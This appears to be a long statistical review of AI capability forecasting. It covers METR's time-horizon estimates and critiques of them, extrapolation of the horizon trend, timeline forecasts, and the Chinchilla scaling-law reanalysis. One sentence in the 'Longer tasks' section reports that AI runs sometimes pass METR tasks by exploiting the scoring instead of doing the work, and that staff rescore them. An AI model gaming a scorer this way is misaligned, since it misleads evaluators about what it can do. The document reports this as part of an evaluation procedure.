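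Average error over all tasks is a weak test of a horizon, however, because most tasks are much shorter or longer than any one system's horizon, and nearly any curve predicts those well. Nguyen and Fithian therefore also scored the horizons directly. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. For a 50% horizon, each adds 0.5.

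They also tested whether difficulty for AI systems rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. They replaced the straight line with a flexible increasing curve shared by all systems. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise.

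METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate curve to each system, and these predicted held-out results less well than the common-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian's shared curve beat the logistic on all 12 scores. The gains came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so using the shared curve changes earlier horizon estimates more than the latest ones.

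### Private tasks

About 15% of the suite is public, so an AI system may have trained on the answers. Barry refitted the curves without the 34 public tasks. The 50% horizon moved by 5 to 10% for most systems, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five problems, the previous version, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0 to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple tests found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench problems. The problems involve optimizing a program, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of that type. Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon. That is plausible, but it also means the 12-hour figure depended heavily on one kind of task.

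### Noise in human task times

The formula treats each task's human time as known exactly. Barry estimated the errors in these times from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both an expert's estimate and measured times. About 80% of individual measured times fall within a factor of 3 of the true value, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

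Errors in the recorded task times don't cancel out. The longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that are too high, so a system that solves those tasks gets too much credit. This raises the estimated 50% horizon of a system whose horizon is close to the longest tasks in the suite. The errors also weaken the relation between recorded time and success, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the estimated 80% horizon.

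Barry's first test was to cap all task times at eight hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10 to 15%. The second used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Add random errors to the task times, in proportion to the errors they are thought to contain already.
2. Refit the curve on 200 such data sets at each of several noise levels.
3. Fit a trend of the horizon against the added noise.
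4. Follow the trend backwards to the point where the original errors would vanish.

The correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It also narrowed the range of estimates from four of the rival curves, from about 8.4 to 12 hours before the correction to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after it. Some of the disagreement between curves may therefore have come from noise in the times.

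The last step extrapolates to a noise level that nobody can observe. In simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%, and called this the least certain part of the analysis.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, found an effect in the opposite direction. METR leaves out attempts in which the human failed, although a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa had defended leaving them out by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%,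 but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Results that the curve misses

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, compared METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its results grouped by task length. METR had estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. Claude succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 percentage points, and never on tasks of two to four hours. The curve passed below the 95% interval for the first group. The two groups together contained just 14 tasks, and most of the six longer ones were cybersecurity contests. Anthropic may have avoided training Claude on such material, shash42 suspects, because it could help attackers.

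The misfit is weaker evidence against the curve than it looks. If the margin of 15 points around 60% is a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 41 independent results, but the range contained only eight tasks. METR's curve gives Claude about a 40% chance of success on a 90-minute task. If each task counts as a single trial, five or more successes in eight would occur about 17% of the time. The curve gives about 25% for a three-hour task, so six failures in six would occur about 18% of the time. The probability of both is about 3%, but shash42 noticed the pattern after seeing the graph, as Kruschke did with his twist in the residuals. There are too few tasks to establish whether the curve is right or wrong.

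A METR employee replied to shash42 that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and give a similar trend over time. Another commenter had used local regression to re-estimate the horizons only from tasks close to them in length. The trend was similar, but the intervals were somewhat wider, because a logistic fit also draws on results from much shorter and longer tasks. The logistic fit's narrower intervals are justified only if the logistic shape is right.

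shash42 also found that each system's overall accuracy, combined with a fixed slope, was enough to reproduce METR's trend. This follows from the mathematics. When all systems attempt the same tasks and share one slope, the best-fitting horizon depends only on a system's total weighted score, whichever tasks it solved. A system that failed every easy task and solved enough hard ones would get the same horizon as one with the opposite pattern. The common slope predicts best on METR's data, so the time horizon is close to a test score converted into hours, and evaluators have to look at residuals to learn whether a system's failures are where the curve predicts.

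Cozmin Ududec examined those residuals in a talk for FAR.AI, *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*. Ududec applied the Q3 check described earlier, correlating the residuals of pairs of METR's tasks across AI systems, and also correlated the residuals of pairs of systems across tasks. Both sets of correlations formed blocks. Certain systems tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and certain tasks tended to be unexpectedly easy or hard for the same systems.

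Ududec then built a different statistical model, in which a task consists of n steps that must all go well. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, each one conditional on success so far:

p = π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ = exp(−Σ(−log πᵢ)).

In the model, the sum in the exponent grows roughly as a power of n and depends on both the system and the task. If every step carried the same risk, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in METR's fit for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth.

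With this model, the blocks across AI systems disappeared, but the blocks across tasks remained. Ududec did not know whether the remaining structure came from the mix of tasks or from another fault in the model. Task families are an obvious possible cause, and one of Nguyen and Fithian's models gives each family its own effect, which would account for correlations within a family. METR resamples whole families, so its error bars account for dependence within families, but not for dependence between families that need the same skill.

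### The dispute over 80% horizons

An AI system that succeeds half the time is of limited use for many jobs, so people often look at the 80% horizon instead. This term can mean either the task length at which the system has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from all tasks of that length.

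The two definitions differ because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, and that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are 3 logits easier, and a third are 3 logits harder. Its chances of success are then 80%, 99% and 17%, which average 65%, so it reaches an average of 80% only on shorter tasks. The average falls below 80% because easier tasks can raise the chance of success by at most 20 points, while the harder ones here lower it by 63. At 50%, the gains and losses balance, so the two definitions agree.

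In another LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted an item response model in which each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss obtained 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. Moss argued that METR was estimating the first quantity, that the second is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's figures were therefore roughly ten times too high.

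A METR researcher replied that the fit is closer to the random-task definition. The curve near one hour reflects every run on every task of about that length, including the hard ones, and METR never calculates a typical difficulty. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR was estimating success on typical tasks, but doubted that it was estimating success on random tasks either, because that would require averaging over the distribution of difficulties.

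METR's argument is stronger here. A regression of success on task length estimates the average success rate at each length, and that average already includes the variation in difficulty. A statistical model needs to average over difficulty explicitly only if it first separates difficulty from length, as Moss's does. Separately, the logistic formula may have the wrong shape to fit the data well near 80%.

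A statistician who works with METR reported results from another Bayesian model. It also used the random-task definition, but its 80% horizons for recent AI systems were about twice METR's, mostly within the range of uncertainty. Its results probably differ from Moss's because the two models handle tasks differently when METR had only an expert's estimate of the human time. Moss's model counts errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. The statistician defined the horizon using only tasks that people had completed. Moss accepted that this could explain the gap, and said that any model of the human times based on the public data would depend heavily on the prior.

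Nguyen and Fithian's second model also gives each task a random difficulty and averages over it, but lets the spread of difficulties change with task length. It predicted held-out results better than the common-slope logistic curve at the 80% level, and for the strongest systems the two curves nearly coincided. An item response model therefore need not produce horizons a tenth as long as METR's. Assuming the same spread at every length probably explains much of why Moss's values are so low, although nobody has tested this directly.

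### The choice of tasks and the choice of curve

Barry and Kwa both think the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks in the suite and often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction. For Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Barry's alternative curves mostly stayed within such intervals.

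| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 12.0 hours |
| Success on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all AI systems | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for noisy task times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

METR's view is right, and its intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling task families shows how the horizon would change with a different selection of similar tasks, but cannot represent kinds of work that the suite lacks. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. If the time a task takes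 humans is so weakly related to its difficulty for AI, no choice of curve can produce a meaningful horizon.

The curve still deserves attention because its errors tend to go in one direction. Resampling gives a spread around the fitted value, but a curve that is too flat shifts the value itself, and adding more tasks of the same lengths would not correct that shift. Both problems come from having too few tasks between 10 and 100 hours long. With plenty of them, success rates near 50% could be observed directly, and failures on one-minute tasks would hardly affect the estimate.

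Suppose a safety policy required extra safeguards once a system's 50% horizon reached eight hours. Opus 4.6 would be well over the limit in METR's fit, slightly over with a common slope, and under it with private tasks only or with the noise correction. A developer who could choose the analysis afterwards could get either answer. With uncertainty this large, the policy would be better if it required the safeguards unless the whole uncertainty interval was below the limit.

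### Longer tasks

METR has since changed the original paper's suite of about 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR (2026) moved the tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 AI systems it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the release, METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The procedure METR later described is to run each task six times. Software and staff also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

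METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems solved most of it. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful.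 Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the strongest systems can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The longer tasks address the main weakness of the March fit by extending the data further past the point where the curve crosses 50%. But few people will spend weeks on a timed task, and Faisal writes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. If these are as inaccurate as the earlier estimates, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 or 160.

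The relation between human time and difficulty may also change at these lengths. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that the roughly straight line is not guaranteed to continue beyond 30 hours, and that checks that assume a straight line would not detect a bend. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI systems against its human time. On the older suite, that plot showed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If there were a similar stretch between one week and one month, a small improvement in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon.

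## Extrapolating the time-horizon trend

METR's analysis has a second stage. After estimating each system's horizon, METR plots the horizons against release dates and fits a straight line to their logarithms by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared residuals:

log₂ h_j = a + b·D_j + e_j.

Here h_j is the horizon of system j, D_j is its release date in months, and e_j is the residual. The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster rate.

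A constant doubling time means that the horizon takes as long to grow from one hour to two hours as from one month to two months. Nothing in the first stage implies this. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential trend is purely an empirical pattern.

The slope is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human task times. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the line shows.

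### Four growth curves

Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, combines the two stages using the item response model described earlier. Ability follows a chosen curve over time, and a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. Moss fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and calculated when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year figure with a forecast of when AI could take over coding.

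| Curve for ability | Parameters | Mean date for one month | Mean date for 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never | None |

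The leave-one-out scores of the four curves differed by at most about 6 points, and by about 3 when Moss added METR's older systems. The curves' Brier scores, which measure the squared error of predicted probabilities, were almost identical.

The disagreement comes from the range where there are no data. One month to 125 years is a factor of 1,500, or 10.6 doublings. The linear curve covers it in 46 months, which matches its doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic curve takes 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling. Each interval in the table is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none includes uncertainty about the curve. Moss adds that each interval is too narrow even if its curve is right, because the model treats human task times as known.

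Moss also tried a curve where ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so any forecast from this curve would repeat the analyst's assumption.

METR defends the exponential because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. It also makes estimates of acceleration fragile.

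### Why leave-one-out scores cannot choose

A leave-one-out score tests interpolation, or prediction within the range of the data. If an analyst removes Claude Opus 4.5's result on one task, its results on the other tasks still indicate its ability, so the growth curve hardly affects the prediction, provided the statistical model lets systems deviate from the curve. Removing all of a system's results is a harder test, but the systems released just before and after it still constrain the fit.

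Measurements of existing systems provide little evidence about horizons in later years. Suppose METR had measured 14 systems released at even intervals over two years, with horizons that scatter around the trend by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. Least squares would then estimate the curvature, the coefficient on time squared, with a standard error of 0.39 doublings per year squared. A curve with that much curvature would differ from the straight line by at most 18% during the two years. One year after the last system, it would predict a horizon 2.7 times as long as the line does, and after five years, about 16,000 times as long.

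This calculation treats the 14 systems as independent, but a few companies build most of them, successive versions share methods and training data, and METR measures them all on the same tasks. The true uncertainty about curvature is therefore larger.

### One bend or continuing acceleration

A METR researcher replied to Moss that the nonlinear curves would probably fit the data back to 2019 poorly, except perhaps a power law close to linear. When Moss added the older systems, the trajectory had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

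A data science student followed up by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 before it to 3.14 after. Bayesian stacking, which finds the mixture of models that best predicts left-out data, gave the broken line 64% of the weight and the single line 36%, but the student said the two fitted almost equally well. METR's doubling times of seven and four months differ by a factor of less than two, so much of the nearly eightfold change in slope is probably due to the small number of early systems in the fit.

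A single bend in the trend and a continuing acceleration lead to different forecasts. If growth sped up once, for instance because companies adopted a new training method, the forecast should extend the straight line that follows the bend. Extending a quadratic curve instead assumes that growth will keep accelerating.

The student also compared distributions for how long people took to do METR's tasks. The leave-one-out scores were −1097.5 for a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, −1164.9 for a log-normal and −1219.3 for a Weibull. The same kind of score separated these models clearly because METR has many human attempts at tasks of similar length, whereas it has no data on systems from 2030.

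Another LessWrong author argued for hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, in a different measure: the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to that of METR's human participants. If both success curves are logistic, they cross where

log t = (α − α_h) / (β − β_h),

with α and β for the AI system's intercept and slope, and α_h and β_h for the human ones. As the two slopes approach each other, the denominator goes to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. For Opus 4.5 it was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, it fell to 35.9 minutes. The author agreed that nobody should take the first figure literally, but argued that the date at which AI catches up with people would move only from early to late 2026.

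A critic replied that the slopes show no consistent trend. The ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon, which depends only on the slope, varied between 4.3 and 6.8 for OpenAI's systems from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and was 10.6 for Opus 4.5. The author acknowledged that the trend across companies was not statistically significant without Opus 4.5. The critic has the stronger argument, because separate slopes are noisy and predicted held-out results less well than a common slope.

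*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more plausible reason to expect acceleration, which is that month-long software projects often consist of shorter pieces that different people can do. If so, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by dividing up the work, and the horizon would rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

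The trend in time horizons can also curve while ability grows steadily. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates from their item response model and found them almost identical to METR's horizons. The match was closer than that of the horizons from their own model. METR's straight line may therefore reflect steady growth in ability, and the same growth would look like acceleration when measured in human time wherever longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

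### The record of forecasts since March 2025

Later measurements provide a stronger test. The forecasts below start from METR's original estimate of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and apply METR's two published rates. The LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the measurements for the first three systems.

| System and release | Measured 50% horizon | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months |
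|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 92 minutes | 70 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 110 minutes | 92 minutes | 127 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 137 minutes | 101 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 7.1 hours |

Forecasts using the seven-month rate were too low for all five systems, by a factor of 2 for Opus 4.5 and a factor of 4 for Opus 4.6. Forecasts using the four-month rate were within 16% for the first four systems and 41% too low for the fifth. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes the four-month forecast but not the seven-month one.

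This record fits a four-month doubling time better than METR's headline figure of seven months, but METR had offered four months only as a possibility. A forecaster had to decide in advance whether the recent speed-up would last.

Forecasts of faster growth proved too high in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very rapid progress, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. A METR researcher later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably Opus 4.5.

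The errors went the other way in 2026. On 14 January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half that median. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take humans more than eight hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised the forecast to over 100 hours but doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long.

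By 20 November 2026, when METR published its new suite, the four-month rate implied a time horizon of 36 hours and the seven-month rate implied 7.7 hours. The week-long tasks that Faisal reported fit the 36-hour figure much better. This comparison is rougher than the earlier one because the new suite isn't directly comparable with the old one, and completing some week-long tasks doesn't establish a 50% success rate.

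### Rolling-origin tests

A single starting date can flatter a curve by luck. Rolling-origin testing repeats the exercise from many dates:

1. Choose a date and fit each growth curve only to horizons published by then.
2. Predict the horizons of the next systems, with probabilities as well as a central value.
3. Compare the predictions with the later measurements.
4. Move the date forward and repeat.

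This is the time-series version of held-out data, and each round resembles the test on later months that the flight-delay model failed.

Published doubling times allow a rough version of the test. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at the 135-day rate gives a time horizon of four hours for Opus 4.5, 17% below the measured 4.8 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with a four-month doubling time gives 7.3 hours for Opus 4.6, well below the measured 12 hours.

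That last error, which looks like acceleration, depends on how METR fits the results of one system, Opus 4.6. Fitting a common slope, or using only private tasks, would bring its horizon close to the four-month forecast, though a proper test would also re-estimate the starting point the same way.

A full test would also need the figures that were available at the date of each forecast. METR revised its task suite and software in early 2026, so an analyst who reconstructs earlier forecasts from today's data set would be using information that nobody had at the time. The analyst should decide in advance which version of a later measurement counts as the outcome.

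Long forecasts are still almost impossible to test. Only one full twelve-month test and most of a second have fit into the time since March 2025. A five-year test ending now would have little data to fit beyond GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The outcomes have also become less informative. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, with some support from information provided by Anthropic. But results without an upper bound would also be consistent with much faster growth. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November analysis that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

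### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is a system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for such a system from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

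By August the group had added other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the weaknesses of the horizon method "huge". They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how much growth would accelerate as effective compute increased.

The November update forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extended several trends other than the time horizon:

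| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported speed-up of staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

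The first four methods are simple extrapolations, and they aren't four independent confirmations. For example, the second method and one version of the fourth both use the self-reported speed-ups.

The full model simulates how automation feeds back into the pace of research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a figure they derived from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model.

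That amounts to a failed predictive check, though METR's estimate is uncertain. Filtering selects the parameter values that could have produced the unexpected result, but it can't correct a wrong assumption in the model's structure. The forecast also depends on which observations the filter uses, and it moved later when the group added a requirement that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the original forecast missed and reached no strong conclusion, so the February date deserves less confidence than a forecast from a model that had predicted well.

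### How far to extend the line

The main argument for a simple trend is its forecasting record. The recent rate predicted most systems over the following year within measurement uncertainty, while the forecasts for 2025 that assumed acceleration were too high by factors of about three to six. A straight line on a log scale also has only two parameters, and its slope changes little even when the human times contain large errors. The recent exponential is the best starting point for forecasts up to a year ahead, with a range at least as wide as the error for Opus 4.6.

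Over longer periods, the choice of curve has to rest on evidence about what causes the growth. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, but forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up growth. A few dozen related time horizons cannot settle this disagreement, but data on computing budgets and research productivity might.

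Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the extrapolations on different grounds. Extending METR's trend through a general capability index gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work. Much of that gap could arise because benchmark tasks differ from real ones. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is direct evidence about growth, but it covers only four months at one company.

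For safety planning, the early end of the forecasts matters most. Suppose a developer needs a year to prepare safeguards for systems with a one-month horizon. The 95% interval for reaching that horizon begins in March 2028 under Moss's linear curve and in March 2027 under the quadratic. To be ready by the earlier date, the developer would have had to start in March 2026, a year sooner than under the linear curve. Since the data cannot rule out the quadratic curve, a developer who waits for enough data to distinguish the two may start too late.

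## Scaling laws that predict larger models

METR's trend line uses release dates to stand in for everything companies do to improve their systems. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts a language model's performance directly from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat, and some safety rules rely on the same idea.

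The best-known form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. A and B set their size, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts the first penalty by about 22%. The sum of the two penalties, L − E, is the excess loss. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

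### The Chinchilla reanalysis

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published this formula in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They estimated the best balance of model size and training data in three ways. The first two methods gave estimates of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. The third method was to fit the formula, and the published fitted values implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

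In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the third method without access to the original data. They reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper. The graph was stored as a drawing with a separate coloured dot for each run. Each dot's position gave the model's size and the computing power used, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs but left out five in which the model was trained on very little data for its size. Those five had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar computing power.

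The residuals of the published formula were not centred on zero. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, the residuals clustered tightly around zero, and the new fit was closer to the data for 90% of the runs. Rounding caused much of the error. The original paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a run with 100 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the data penalty by 13%.

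With the digits restored, the two sets of residuals looked much alike on a graph, but the log-likelihood of the published fit was still 42 points lower. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which changed the scale and made the optimizer stop before it reached the best fit. The graph had revealed the rounding but not this second fault, which showed up only in the likelihood comparison.

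The published interval was also too narrow. According to the formula, the best model size is proportional to C^a, where C is the computing power and a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs.

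The optimizer also caused the narrow interval. Hoffmann's team had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, and each refit stopped before it had moved far from its starting point. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data independently and obtained an interval 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by using a common shortcut, starting every refit from the original solution.

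The refitted formula still supports the practical advice, since it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds up under various changes to the analysis. Forecasts of the loss are more sensitive. For three training runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the table shows the losses predicted by the published formula, with its digits restored, and by the refitted formula.

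| Training run | Loss, published formula | Loss, refitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 2.2 trillion parameters (1,000 times Chinchilla's compute) | 1.77 | 1.86 |

The two formulas agree to within 0.001 in the middle of the data but diverge outside that range, so a check that used only models of about a billion parameters would have passed both.

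### How errors grow with distance

Suppose a scaling curve gives the right excess loss for the largest run so far, but its exponent is wrong by 0.01. After a thousandfold scale-up, the forecast excess loss will be off by a factor of 1000^0.01, or about 7%. After a millionfold scale-up, it will be off by 15%. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard errors for α and β were about 0.02, twice the error in this example. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) notes that the forecast uncertainty due to the exponent grows with the logarithm of the scale-up factor, and that having to estimate E adds more uncertainty.

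A developer would need about 47% more computing power to offset a 7% error in excess loss, because excess loss in the refitted Chinchilla formula falls only as C^−0.18 when model size and data are in balance.

The small runs don't all affect a forecast equally. A run's leverage is the weight that its result carries in the forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derive it for the simple case in which E is known, so that the logarithm of excess loss, y, falls on a straight line against the logarithm of scale, u. The least-squares forecast at a larger scale u* is a weighted sum of the K results, Σ h_j y_j, with

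h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²,

where ū is the average of the u values. Lourie and colleagues work out the weights for four evenly spaced runs and a forecast one step beyond the largest. The last column applies the same formula three steps beyond, which is a thousandfold extrapolation if each run is ten times as large as the one before.

| Run | Leverage, one step beyond | Leverage, three steps beyond |
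|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Largest | 1.0 | 1.6 |

If the excess loss of the largest run is 1% too high, the forecast three steps out is 1.6% too high. If the excess loss of the smallest run is too high, the forecast is too low, because raising that end of the line makes it steeper.

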